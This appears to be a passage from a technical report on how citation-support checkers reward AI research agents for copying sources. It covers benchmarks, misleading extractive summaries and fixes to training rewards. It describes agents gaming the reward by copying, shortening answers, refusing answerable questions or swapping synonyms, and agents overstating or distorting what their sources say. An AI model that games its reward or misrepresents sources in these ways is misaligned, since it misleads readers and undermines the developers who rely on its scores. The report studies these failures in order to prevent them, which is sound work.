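The paraphrased answers also took longer to check than the quoted ones. Worledge and colleagues found that some of the freer answers took up to three times as long per sentence. Unsupported sentences take longer to judge, but the difference remained when the researchers counted only fully supported sentences. The number of citations does not fully explain the difference either, because Gemini never gave more than one per sentence, yet its sentences took longer to check than the quoted answers or any of the three rewrites.

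Readers took about as long to check a whole condensed answer as a whole quoted one, or longer, even though the condensed answers were shorter.

A reader checking a marked quotation has to find it in the source and make sure that the context doesn't change its meaning, but they don't have to decide whether two different wordings mean the same thing, as they would with a paraphrase. The annotators also knew that every quotation was exact, because their instructions said so and software had matched the quotations to the sources.

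When a system copies a source nearly verbatim without quotation marks, readers can't tell which words come from the source or whether the system has changed any of them. Searching the page for the same words may still save them some time, but the study did not include unmarked copies. Even an exact quotation can mislead if it is taken out of context.

How much this matters depends on what readers want to do with the answer. In a survey of 200 people by Worledge and colleagues, those who had used both search engines and chatbots preferred search engines for high-stakes questions, partly because they could see where the information came from. The researchers recommend quotation for work such as legal research, where a professional needs to find the relevant passages and will draw the conclusions. They also suggest quoting sources for the most important claims in an answer and wording the rest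 freely. A writer could then state a report's conclusions in their own words and still make the evidence quick to check.

### Citation support and synthesis in research reports

Newer evaluations of research agents score the content or analysis of a report separately from its citations. The two scores often diverge, but not in a consistent direction.

*DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tests systems on writing the related-work sections of 63 recent papers. One score is the share of key facts from the human-written section that the system's version includes. Another is the share of the system's sentences that nearby citations fully support. OpenAI's DeepResearch included the most key facts, 39%, but only 14% of its sentences had full support, which tied for the lowest figure. An open pipeline that the researchers built with GPT-4.1 and o3 included 38% of the key facts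 and had full support for 76% of its sentences, so good coverage of the facts does not require weak citations.

A second experiment shows that citation scores can be a poor measure of content. A version of the pipeline using GPT-4.1 and Claude first wrote the sections from sources it found itself, then wrote them again from the important papers the human authors had cited.

| Sources | Key facts included | Sentences fully supported | Citation precision |
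|---|---|---|---|
| Found by the system | 31% | 89.5% | 94.4% |
| Chosen by the human authors | 49% | 89.9% | 95.5% |

With better sources, the sections included over 50% more of the key facts, but their citation scores barely changed. Even then, sections with almost perfect citations left out about half of the key facts. A good section might reasonably omit some of them, since they come from only one human-written version. Counting key facts is also an imperfect test of synthesis, because a system could copy them from the sources one at a time.

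*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring synthesis. It sets 50 expert-level report tasks and scores the soundness of each report's analysis out of 10. A separate information-integrity score covers whether the claims are factual and whether the cited pages support them. Three models each wrote reports with and without web search.

| Model | Analysis, no search | Analysis, search | Integrity, no search | Integrity, search |
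|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 5.32 | 4.44 | 1.14 | 5.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.70 | 5.14 | 2.27 | 6.92 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.21 | 6.05 | 2.11 | 5.57 |

All three models scored higher on integrity and lower on analysis with search, although GPT-5.2's analysis score fell very little. Han and colleagues suggest that outside material can make a report's definition of the problem and the structure of its argument less clear. Copying could have the same effect, since a report assembled from other people's sentences tends to follow their arguments, but the benchmark did not measure how much the reports copied.

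Search was also bound to raise the integrity scores, because a model without it has to cite pages from memory. A fairer comparison uses only the eight systems that did search. Among these, analysis and integrity scores were almost unrelated, with a correlation of about 0.07. GPT-5.2 with search had the best analysis and the second-lowest integrity. But GPT-5.2 also judged the analysis, so it may have favoured its own reports.

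Another evaluation, *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025), used GPT-4o to judge 100 reports from each of four commercial systems. Qwen, which had the highest average citation support, also scored highest on insight, meaning analysis that goes beyond compiling information. Perplexity scored lowest on both. Its reports were less than a quarter as long as any other system's, which left less room for analysis.

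This result rests on only four systems, so it is as fragile as the one from 2023. The correlation between insight and average support is about 0.77, and chance alone would produce one at least that strong 23% of the time. If support is measured as the share of citations that fully support their claim, the correlation falls to about 0.21. Qwen's lead also needs independent confirmation, because four of the eight researchers work at Alibaba, which makes Qwen, and the team had refined the judge's prompts on Qwen's reports.

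The way a benchmark checks citations can create a conflict between support and synthesis. Fan and colleagues check each source separately, which puts claims that combine sources at a disadvantage. *DRBench* (2025), a benchmark for business research, counts any insight without a citation as unfactual, which would include a sound conclusion the agent drew from evidence cited elsewhere in the report.

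*DeepSynth-Eval* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing synthesis without scoring citations. A model receives the papers behind a published survey and writes a report on the same subject. A judge then works through a checklist, adding a point for each item the report gets right and subtracting one for each it gets wrong. Some items concern organisation, such as sorting methods into specified categories or comparing datasets in a table. Copying a single passage would rarely satisfy these. Running a citation check on the same reports would show whether the systems that synthesise best also have the best-supported claims.

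None of these evaluations measured word overlap with the sources, so they cannot show whether copying explains why a report has strong citations but weak analysis. *Super Research* (2026) includes a measure that would catch one form of copying. It penalises reports that rely on a single source throughout, a sign that they summarise one document instead of combining several. But the benchmark uses this measure only as a diagnostic and leaves it out of the main score.

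## Copied sentences that still misrepresent the source

Copying may have made Bing Chat's answers less useful in 2023, though a developer might accept that if the copied text were accurate. Copied text often is accurate, as in OpenAI's 2019 experiment, but a sentence that is true in its source can mislead in a new context. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, measured how often this happens in summaries made entirely of copied text.

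They collected summaries of 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles from 16 extractive systems, which select text from the article without changing its words. Most select whole sentences, but one joins fragments of sentences. All the summaries kept the article's order. Two annotators read each of the 1,600 summaries alongside its article and looked for five kinds of error.

### Five kinds of error

Coreference errors involve what a word such as "it" refers to, and discourse errors involve how one piece of text connects to the next. The percentages are shares of all summaries, and one summary can have several errors.

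- **Incorrect coreference (3.9%):** a pronoun or a phrase such as "the ship" refers to something different from what it meant in the article. One article says that most climbers fail to reach the top of Everest and that they leave trash there. "That's why", it continues, an Indian army team plans to collect waste. A summary left out the trash, so the team seemed to be going because climbers fail.
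- **Incomplete coreference (15.4%):** the reader can't tell what the pronoun refers to. One summary reports that a regulator is fining a gas company and continues "According to its website", which could be either one's website.
- **Incorrect discourse (1.1%):** a linking word or fragment connects to the wrong text. One summary put "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash", which suggests a false cause of death.
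- **Incomplete discourse (10.7%):** a linking word or fragment has lost the text it needs, as in a summary that opens with "But they do leave their trash."
- **Other misleading information (4.9%):** the selection gives a wrong impression. In one article, a 124-pound woman beats teams of football players and wrestlers in a steak-eating contest. The summary mentions the players, the wrestlers, the one-sided result and the 13 pounds of steak, but not the woman, so the big men seem to have won.

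### How serious the errors were

In total, 484 summaries (30.3%) had at least one error, but that figure includes summaries that were confusing rather than false. Under Zhang and colleagues' definitions, only incorrect coreference and incorrect discourse mean that the article no longer entails the summary, and these affected at most 81 summaries (5.1%). Zhang and colleagues cite a 2018 finding that articles from the same collection did not entail about 30% of their reworded summaries. By this standard, copying was much safer than the rewording systems of that time, though current models reword more accurately.

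The 5.1% probably understates the harm, because an incomplete sentence can also give readers a false belief. One article says that early news reports called the Busby girls the first all-female quintuplets born in the US, then explains that the reports were wrong. A summary kept only the words "the Busby girls were the first all-female quintuplets", dropping both the attribution and the correction. Yet the error is classed as incomplete discourse.

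The share of misleading selections is also uncertain. The 4.9% includes only summaries that both annotators called misleading. Adding those that only one annotator called misleading would raise it to 9.3%.

The number of errors depended on where the copied text came from. Copying an article's first three sentences produced about 5 errors per 100 summaries (counting each kind at most once per summary). Copying the sentences that best matched a human-written summary produced 63, because those sentences often came from the middle of the article and had lost their context. The 2019 copier usually began with the article's opening words, so it tended to copy from the part where errors were least likely.

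### Why checkers missed the errors

Zhang and colleagues compared the human labels with five existing metrics and their own detector, ExtEval. In the table, a correlation of 1 means a metric's scores get worse exactly in step with the errors, and 0 means no relation. ROUGE-2 F1 measures overlap with a human-written summary, and BERTScore compares a language model's internal representations of the words in two texts.

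| Metric | Incorrect coreference | Incomplete coreference | Incorrect discourse | Incomplete discourse | Other misleading | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 F1 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.07 | −0.14 | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| FactCC | −0.04 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| DAE | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| QuestEval | 0.09 | 0.14 | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| BERTScore | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
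| ExtEval | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.54 |

FactCC gave 15 of the 16 systems average scores between 0.90 and 1.00, and DAE flagged almost no errors in any of them. FactCC's training data used unaltered source sentences as examples of faithful text, so it learned to pass them. Its correlation of 0.24 with incorrect discourse probably comes from the system that joins fragments, which had the most errors of this kind and the lowest FactCC score (0.77). FactCC may have scored that system low only because its sentences were broken.

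A checker that compares one sentence at a time with the source would pass these sentences even if it were perfectly accurate and had no overlap bias, so better training would not solve the problem. The source contains the copied sentence and therefore entails it. Readers work out what "they" means from the previous sentence of the summary, which the checker does not see. The copied sentence also contains no sign that anything was omitted.

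Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, found the same weakness in texts that combine true facts misleadingly. They split 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes into events, reordered them, and had GPT-4o-mini write a new story from each new sequence. In one example, a man is violent before his girlfriend leaves him and goes out with someone else. The reordered story makes the violence look like a reaction to her going out.

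Zheng and colleagues scored each checker by how often it would rate a true text above a false one, where guessing gives 50%. FactScore, using GPT-4o-mini to check facts one by one, scored 50.5%. The same model scored 64.2% when it judged the whole text. Their own method, which compares the order of events as well as the facts, scored 65.3%. A 2026 judge would probably do better than GPT-4o-mini on whole texts, but it would still miss a false order if it received only one fact at a time. The stories were rewritten, so they test misleading combinations of facts, not copying itself.

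Researchers still use such metrics on extractive summaries. *StrucSum* (2025) acknowledges that these summaries can combine sentences misleadingly, but it uses FactCC and SummaC to measure their factual consistency. The two versions of SummaC that Zheng and colleagues tested scored only 52% and 56% on the reordered stories.

### What ExtEval detects

ExtEval adds up the results of four tests:

1. Software groups the expressions that refer to the same thing, in the article and again in the summary. The test flags an expression that belongs to different groups in the two texts.
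2. The second test flags a pronoun or a phrase such as "the man" if it is the first mention of something in the summary but not in the article.
3. The third looks for linking words such as "but" without the neighbouring sentence they need, and for fragments that have lost the preceding part of their sentence.
4. The last measures how far the summary's average sentiment differs from the article's.

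The tests are best at detecting missing context. The second test had a correlation of 0.48 with incomplete coreference, and the third had a correlation of 0.61 with incomplete discourse. The sentiment test had a correlation of only 0.14 with misleading selections, which often leave the tone unchanged.

ExtEval's overall correlation of 0.54 is probably inflated, because Zhang and colleagues built its word lists from terms that were frequent in the same summaries it was tested on. On a separate set of human ratings covering four extractive systems, its correlation with ratings of individual summaries was 0.10, slightly below BERTScore's 0.13.

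Zhang and colleagues also checked 32 coreferences that ExtEval had flagged as incorrect, and 28 were. They calculate that ExtEval found 28 of the 60 incorrect coreferences that people had labelled, a recall of 46.7%. These counts would imply a correlation of about 0.63 with the labels, but the paper reports 0.25 for this test. One possible explanation is that the annotators had missed some of the 28, in which case the true recall is lower.

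### A report that copies correctly and misleads

The following invented example shows how a cited report could have the same problem. The first source is a town's report on its lake:

> The town tested the water at all four lake beaches every week. In early July, the water was safe for swimming at every beach. On 14 July, the town closed the beaches because of toxic algae. They stayed closed until September.

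The second is an article about the town's indoor pool:

> With the lake closed, many people went to the pool instead. Visitor numbers doubled over the summer. No swimmer reported an illness.

A user asks whether the lake was safe last summer, and an agent answers with four copied sentences.

| Sentence in the report | Cited source | Lost context |
|---|---|---|
| The town tested the water at all four lake beaches every week. | Lake report | None |
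| In early July, the water was safe for swimming at every beach. | Lake report | The beaches closed on 14 July |
| Visitor numbers doubled over the summer. | Pool article | The visitors went to the pool |
| No swimmer reported an illness. | Pool article | The swimmers were in the pool |

Each sentence has a coverage of 1.0, and its source supports it word for word. If the judge graded each one as relevant and fully supported, DR Tulu's citation reward would be 1.00. Yet a reader would conclude that the lake was safe and popular all summer, when it was closed for about half the season.

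A checker that read the whole report could notice that the last two sentences now seem to be about the lake. It would still pass the first two, which are true and are about the same subject as in the source. To fault them, it would have to search the source for important facts that the report leaves out.

The agent's citation reward would still be 1.00 if it also copied the sentence about the closure, so this reward favours neither including nor omitting it. The agent would learn to include the sentence only if another part of the reward, such as the content score, required it.

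### From summaries to cited reports

The 2022 results come from summaries, so applying them to cited reports is an inference, and the problem could be better or worse in reports. A research agent copies from several documents, often from short passages in the middle of a page, where context is easiest to lose. But it can also change the words it copies, and replacing "they" with "the crew" barely reduces the overlap with the source. A simple program by Zhang and colleagues corrected 16 of the 28 incorrect coreferences by inserting the first mention from the article. Modern agents probably make far fewer coreference and discourse errors than the 2022 systems did, so misleading selection is the more likely problem.

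Selection problems are common in AI answers. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed 2,709 answers from four assistants and found significant problems with context in 14%. One Copilot answer drew on an article about a radio debate but gave only one side.

Another answer, from ChatGPT, said that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. The source listed 219 events, but researchers had investigated only 29 of them and found that climate change had intensified 25. A reader would infer that climate change had intensified 11% of the events investigated, when the share was 86%. The numbers in the answer were correct, so a strict checker could have caught only the word "analysed".

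Research agents have similar problems. The *DeepTRACE* audit (Narayanan Venkit, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found that their answers to debate questions were highly one-sided. Neither this audit nor the broadcasters' study shows how much of the misleading text was copied.

An agent can also quote a source exactly but attach the quotation to a claim that it doesn't support. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception by language models, classes this as "pragmatic distortion". *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) measured it in clinical claims that carried at least one genuine verbatim quotation. By a strict standard, the quotations supported 36% of GPT-4.1-mini's claims, 62% of GPT-5.4-mini's and 79% of GPT-5-mini's. By a lenient standard, they supported 87% to nearly 100%. A language model made these judgments, and it may have rejected some accurate rewordings under the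 strict standard. An ordinary support checker can detect this error, unlike a misleading selection, because the claim itself goes beyond the quotation.

Reports in an agent's own words can also mislead. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, compared the main conclusions of research reports with all the evidence in the documents they cited, including evidence against each conclusion. Across four sets of questions, a judge found that the share of conclusions materially stronger or broader than the evidence was 25% to 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5, 59% to 69% for DR Tulu and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These rates may be too high, since a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's findings at this level.

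A copied sentence at least keeps its own "may" or "in some patients", which weakens the case against copying. But staying close to the sources did not prevent overstatement in reports from QUEST, an open agent. The reports often read more like summaries than syntheses and preserved specific details faithfully, yet the judge marked 55% to 73% of their conclusions as overstated.

Agents may misrepresent sources partly because they see too little of them. On one set of questions, GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna worked mostly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave both models the full documents and told them to match their claims to the evidence, the share of overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. An agent that copied from a snippet would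 keep the qualifications in it but miss any that came later on the page.

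## Testing a checker and reducing the incentive to copy

Before training starts, a developer can find out whether a checker favours copied wording and how much reward a copied report would earn.

### A test with four kinds of claim

The test uses four kinds of claim, because a claim can have high or low word overlap with its source, and the source may or may not support it. The copy, the rewording, the negated copy and the false rewording about the lake are one of each kind.

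To build more sets from real reports, a developer can collect sentences that a system copied from its sources and that people have confirmed as supported. Each sentence then goes through three steps:

1. Reword it without changing its meaning, until few of its two-word sequences match the source.
2. Make one meaning-changing edit to the copied sentence, such as a different name, figure, cause or degree of certainty.
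3. Make the same change of meaning to the rewording.

All four versions come from the same source sentence, so differences between sources can't explain differences between the cells.

The edits should vary, and some supported claims should contain a harmless negation, such as "not dangerous", to reveal a checker that rejects every claim containing "not". Deliberate errors may be easier to catch than those a model makes itself, so the test should also include false claims from real reports, counted separately. Godbole and Jia recommend sampling claims from across the range of overlap and including some whose shared word pairs do not all appear in one chunk of the document. The latter would show whether the checker penalises claims for combining information from different chunks.

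Two people should then compare every claim with its source, without knowing the claim's intended cell or the checker's verdict. They need time and instructions to compare meanings. In the study by Chen and colleagues, about half of the supposedly harmless edits failed such a review, so a developer who wants 200 sets may have to draft 400.

The results are two rates of false rejection and two of false acceptance. The rates below are invented.

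| Checker | Supported copies rejected | Supported rewordings rejected | False copies passed | False rewordings passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours overlap | 5% | 25% | 40% | 15% |
| Strict with all claims | 25% | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| Worse at judging rewordings | 5% | 25% | 15% | 35% |

The average difference in pass rate between copies and rewordings distinguishes the checker that favours overlap from the other two. That checker's pass rate is higher for copies than for rewordings by 20 points among supported claims and 25 points among false claims, an average of 22.5 points. The average for each of the other two checkers is 0.

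Copying can still be rewarded when the average difference is zero. The checker that is worse at judging rewordings passes a supported claim 20 percentage points more often if the policy copies it from the source. The difference on supported claims matters most for the incentive in training.

With 200 claims per cell, an observed rate of 75% has a 95% margin of 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 200), or about 6 points either way. A difference between two cells is less certain, but using the same source sentences for both reduces the uncertainty. Suppose a checker passes 170 of 200 copies and 150 of 200 rewordings, a difference of 10 points. If the cells came from unrelated sentences, the margin would be about 8 points. If they came from the same 200 sentences, and 145 passed in both versions, 25 only as copies and 5 only as rewordings, the margin would be about 5 points.

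### What a copied report earns

The four-cell test covers single claims. To test the whole reward, a developer can submit copied text as the report and see what it scores, as Gao and colleagues did when they tried to cheat their citation benchmark, ALCE. The table gives their scores on ASQA, where correctness is the share of expected short answers found in the text, along with two averages calculated for this report.

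| Answer | Fluency | Correctness | Citation recall | Average of correctness and recall | Average of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 66.6 | 40.4 | 73.6 | 57.0 | 60.2 |
| Whole top search result | 20.8 | 35.1 | 99.4 | 67.3 | 51.8 |
| Its first two sentences | 67.2 | 18.9 | 98.7 | 58.8 | 61.6 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that ALCE withstands these shortcuts, which is true if you read each column of scores separately. But a training reward usually adds the scores together. With equal weights, the first two sentences of a search result would get a higher total than ChatGPT's answer, even with fluency included. Without fluency, the whole search result would beat ChatGPT's answer by 10 points.

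Copying hurts an answer more when the question needs several sources. On ELI5, a set of questions from the Reddit forum for simple explanations, the top search result contained 3% of the expected claims, while ChatGPT's answers contained 12%.

A similar baseline in summarization copies an article's first three sentences. It got the highest factual consistency scores in *Differentiable N-gram Objective on Abstractive Summarization* (2022).

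For a research agent, the baseline should include a more selective copy, made of the retrieved sentences that satisfy the most rubrics. DR Tulu's citation reward for this copy would probably be 1.00 if every tag were valid, so its total reward would depend on the content score. If a report that people consider well synthesised earned the same total, the reward would give the agent no incentive to synthesise.

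Another test that needs no training is to sample several answers per question and keep the one with the highest score. Gao and colleagues did this with four ChatGPT answers, using citation recall as the score. On ASQA, automatic recall rose by 8.6 points and human-judged recall by 4.6. On ELI5, automatic recall rose by 10.2 points and human-judged recall by 8.9. The checker's scores overstated the improvement even under this mild selection, and training involves much stronger selection. Gao and colleagues didn't measure whether the chosen answers copied more.

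### Crediting only what lies above the curve

Once training begins, a support score may rise because the policy has become more accurate in its own words, or only because it copies more. Ladhak and colleagues separated these explanations in 2021 by first measuring how much copying alone can raise faithfulness. They trained four summarizers on examples with different levels of coverage, then plotted each one's faithfulness against its coverage. Joining the four points gives a trade-off curve, and a new system gets credit only for how far it is above the curve at its own level of coverage.

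They tested two existing methods for making summarizers more faithful. Loss Truncation drops the training examples that the model predicts worst, and the DAE method trains only on words that the DAE checker labels as supported. The table shows the results for news headlines. The curve's value comes from straight lines drawn between the four points. The last column shows the difference from the curve for how-to articles.

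| System | Coverage | Faithfulness | Curve at that coverage | Difference | Difference, how-to articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summarizer | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% | −3.8 | −1.2 |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| DAE method | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% | −1.2 | +0.3 |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% | +2.5 | +1.2 |

The last column requires a correction to the paper, because one of its tables appears to have swapped coverage and faithfulness for how-to articles. The systems fall on the sides of the curve that the paper's text describes only if the two columns are swapped. The how-to figures given earlier therefore need swapping too, so that coverage rose from 68% to 91% and faithfulness from 81% to 90%.

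Neither existing method beats the curve on both datasets, and Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of their improvement comes from copying more. The headline figures only partly support this conclusion. Loss Truncation was 3.8 points more faithful than the ordinary summarizer, but along the curve, its extra copying would account for only 0.6 points. The ordinary summarizer started well below the curve, so Loss Truncation could improve on it without doing better than training on examples that copy more. With 200 articles, each faithfulness figure has a margin of error of roughly 3 to 5 points, so even the largest of these differences could be due to chance.

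The selector, their own method, takes the summaries from all four summarizers and uses a retrained version of FactCC to pick the one that copies least among those it classifies as faithful. When the choice was based on human ratings instead, faithfulness for headlines reached 98% at a coverage of only 64%. That result is too optimistic, because the same ratings were used to choose and to score the summaries, but it suggests that a model's samples often already include accurate rewordings.

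### Following a training run

A developer can draw a similar curve before training by having the starting model answer a fixed set of questions at several levels of copying, from mostly quotation to entirely its own words. Suppose the starting model's support score is 80% at a copy share of 20%, 86% at 40%, 91% at 60% and 94% at 80%. If the policy later scores 93% with a copy share of 70%, the curve predicts 92.5%, so almost all of the apparent progress comes from copying. If it scores 90% with a copy share of 40%, it is 4 points above the curve.

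Comparing two answers with equal overlap removes much of the checker's overlap bias, because the bias affects both answers in the same way. But the AI writer may learn to exploit the checker's other weaknesses during training, so the scores should come from people or from a checker that isn't used to compute the reward.

A policy can also rise above the curve without getting better. Pham and colleagues write the support score as

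R = s_a + ρ × (s_c − s_a)

where ρ is the share of copied sentences, and s_c and s_a are the shares of copied and uncopied sentences that the checker passes. For Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA, s_c was 95.8% and s_a was 84.7% before training. Copying every sentence would therefore have raised the score to about 95.8%, yet training on this reward alone raised it to 98.9%. The rest of the gain probably came from the much shorter answers, which left fewer claims to get wrong.

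Pham and colleagues therefore flag a policy if its copy share, refusal rate or share of empty sentences rises more than 3 points above the starting model's. They also flag it if its answers fall below 85% of their original length. A sentence counts as empty if the question alone supports it. They applied the rule to three ordinary training methods, using four models and five test sets. It flagged 55 of the 60 results, and still flagged 29 when they loosened the 3-point limit to 10.

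They also count the sentences in each answer that are both supported and written in the model's own words. Unlike an error rate, this count falls when a policy just writes less.

### Correcting the checker

The most direct remedy is to reduce the checker's bias. A developer can train an entailment classifier on contrasting pairs or rewrite a judge's prompt. The prompt in *DEEPRUBRIC* that describes full support as "almost identical" wording also requires support for only "most information" in the statement, so a judge could give full marks to a copied sentence with one wrong name. A better prompt would require the snippet to state or imply everything in the statement, in any wording. Running the four-cell test with both prompts would show whether the change helps.

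If the checker gives a score, adjusting the cut-off can help, because the best value may be far from the usual 0.5. Pham and colleagues used the model Gemma 4 31B as a separate judge and counted a sentence as an error only if the judge's probability of support was below 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. They chose this cut-off using half of a set of human-labelled answers. On the other half, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.81, compared with 0.75 for the checker used in the reward.

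Separate cut-offs for copied and reworded claims might remove an overlap bias, which no single cut-off can do. A developer could lower the cut-off for reworded claims until supported claims passed equally often in both groups. An accurate policy would then gain nothing by copying, but more false rewordings would pass. Raising the cut-off for copied claims instead would catch more false copies but reject more true ones. Either way, the cut-off should change gradually with overlap. If it changed suddenly, the policy could gain by keeping its overlap just on the side with the lower cut-off.

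Any cut-off can also go out of date as the policy changes. When Godbole and Jia tuned a cut-off on one system's claims about structured data, the average error in other systems' estimated rates of unsupported claims fell from 15.4 points to 6.0, but the error for the worst system was still 13.1. Those systems had not been trained against the checker, so a policy trained against it would need new human labels from time to time.

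### Penalties on overlap

Subtracting points for copied text directly lowers the gain from copying. Pham and colleagues chose the weight of their penalty so that a copied sentence would earn no more on average than one in the model's own words. For Qwen3.5-9B, that weight was only 0.071, but it was enough to make the model refuse most questions. Across the models trained with the penalty, 47% of refusals were on questions that the passages at least partly answered.

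The penalty worked better on Llama-3.1-8B. The model's copy share fell from 38% to 16%, while its refusals rose only from 5% to 7%. It also wrote 1.4 supported sentences of its own per answer, up from 1.1. But on ASQA, its answers included 28% of the expected short answers, down from 35%.

Earlier work on summaries had a similar problem. *Point-less* (2019) describes a reward for word sequences that do not appear in the article being summarised. This reward favoured very short summaries, so it needed a correction for length. Such a reward is also easy to game, as shown by a baseline in *Improving Abstraction in Text Summarization* (2018) that inserts random words from outside the article. One such word in the middle of a copied passage creates four new four-word sequences.

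Swapping synonyms would be harder to notice. Pham and colleagues count only runs of at least five words as copied, so changing "The lake was safe for swimming in early July" to "The lake was secure for bathing in early July" lowers the copy share from 100% to 0%. The change involves no synthesis, and "secure" is a worse word here than "safe".

A penalty for copying can also apply to wording that should stay the same. Suppose a source mentions "the European Convention on Human Rights", and a report says, "In 2019 the court applied the European Convention on Human Rights directly." Six of the sentence's 12 words match the source in one run. Pham and colleagues treat a sentence as copied if at least half its words are in such runs, so this one would count as copied even if the rest was the writer's own. Before measuring overlap, the software should exclude names, figures, defined legal terms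 and marked quotations.

A test should also check for near-copies, which are sentences that overlap with the source slightly too little to count as copied. Pham and colleagues did this for their own method, which gives copied sentences no credit. After training, 9.2% of the models' uncopied sentences were just below the limit for copying, compared with 11.3% before, so the models had not learned to stay just under it.

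A KL penalty or negative rubrics can also restrain copying, but the checker's preference for it remains.

### Quotations in a separate field

If a report has a separate field for evidence, its prose has less need to repeat the source. Software can check that each quotation is exact, and a judge can grade the prose separately.

A fact-checking system in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) keeps a quotation only if it appears as one continuous span in the cited passage. The software ignores differences in spacing and in the style of quotation marks and dashes. An auditor model then decides whether the quotations prove the claim, disprove it or do neither. It must also confirm that it has checked the context and that the quotations cover the whole claim. Another model writes the explanation but can't change the verdict.

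Exact matching can work on a large scale, although the software causes some failures. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) searched for 5.4 million quotations about plants and animals and found 90.1% of them word for word. About 246,000 of the missed quotations came from database fields that the search did not cover. Excluding those, the rate would be about 94%.

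A genuine quotation may not support the claim beside it. In *Verifiable by Construction*, longer claims tended to go further beyond what their quotations supported. By the strict standard, quotations supported 77% of GPT-5.4-mini's clinical claims of under 25 words, but about 52% of its longer ones. GPT-5-mini's rate stayed between 75% and 81% regardless of claim length.

Very short quotations may also lose the context that a claim depends on. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four sizes of model with citations to sentences, paragraphs or whole documents. The best citation length improved attribution quality over sentence-level citations by 2% to 97% (median 40%) and barely changed the correctness of the answers. Paragraphs tended to work best. A report could therefore show readers a short quotation but give the checker the paragraph around it.

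*ACL-Verbatim* (2026) uses complete separation, building on a system that returns only exact passages from research papers. The system can't invent text, but readers must do all the synthesis themselves. *GenProve* (2026) still has the model write prose, but the model labels each citation as a quotation, a compression of the source or an inference from it. A sentence copied with small rewrites still counts as a quotation. Software could check the quotation label by measuring overlap, but if the reward favoured inferences, the model might learn to label everything else as an inference.

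The evidence field doesn't change how the checker scores the prose. If the checker still prefers copied wording, the policy can put a quotation in the field and then repeat it in the report. The field mainly helps by making it more reasonable to withhold credit for copied prose, because exact wording can go in the field instead.

### A separate reward for synthesis

Pham and colleagues' method gives no credit for copied sentences, so the policy has to write supported sentences of its own to earn any reward. Refusing to answer usually earns nothing either, whereas under the copy penalty it could still earn a reward. Without the method's rule against copying, Qwen3.5-9B's copy share averaged 33% instead of 22%, and it wrote 2.6 supported sentences in its own words per answer instead of 3.0.

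Judged as a whole, the trained models' answers were also no worse than the untrained models'. In 75 comparisons, people preferred the trained model's answer 22 times, the untrained model's 12 times, and neither 41 times. But the trained models also answered most of the questions that the untrained models had correctly refused, and on those questions a judge usually preferred the refusal.

This method rewards original wording whether or not the writer has synthesized the sources. A more specific reward could build on Gao and colleagues' test for irrelevant citations. The writer would get it only for a claim that two passages support together but neither supports alone. For the reports about the town, "More people used the pool in the summer when algae closed the lake" would qualify, because the pool article doesn't mention algae and the lake report doesn't mention the pool.

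The same test would accept "Algae closed the lake beaches, and visitor numbers at the pool doubled", which only puts two facts side by side. A checker's mistakes could also make an ordinary rewording look like synthesis. Suppose one passage fully supports a claim, but the checker passes such claims only 75% of the time. If its errors on each input were independent, then in about 19% of cases (0.25 × 0.75) it would reject the claim when given that passage alone but accept it when given both passages.

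A judge would therefore also have to check whether the claim states a relationship between the facts and whether the sources support that relationship. Before using the judge in training, the developer would need to test it on claims that only join facts with "and", and on claims that assert a connection the sources don't support.
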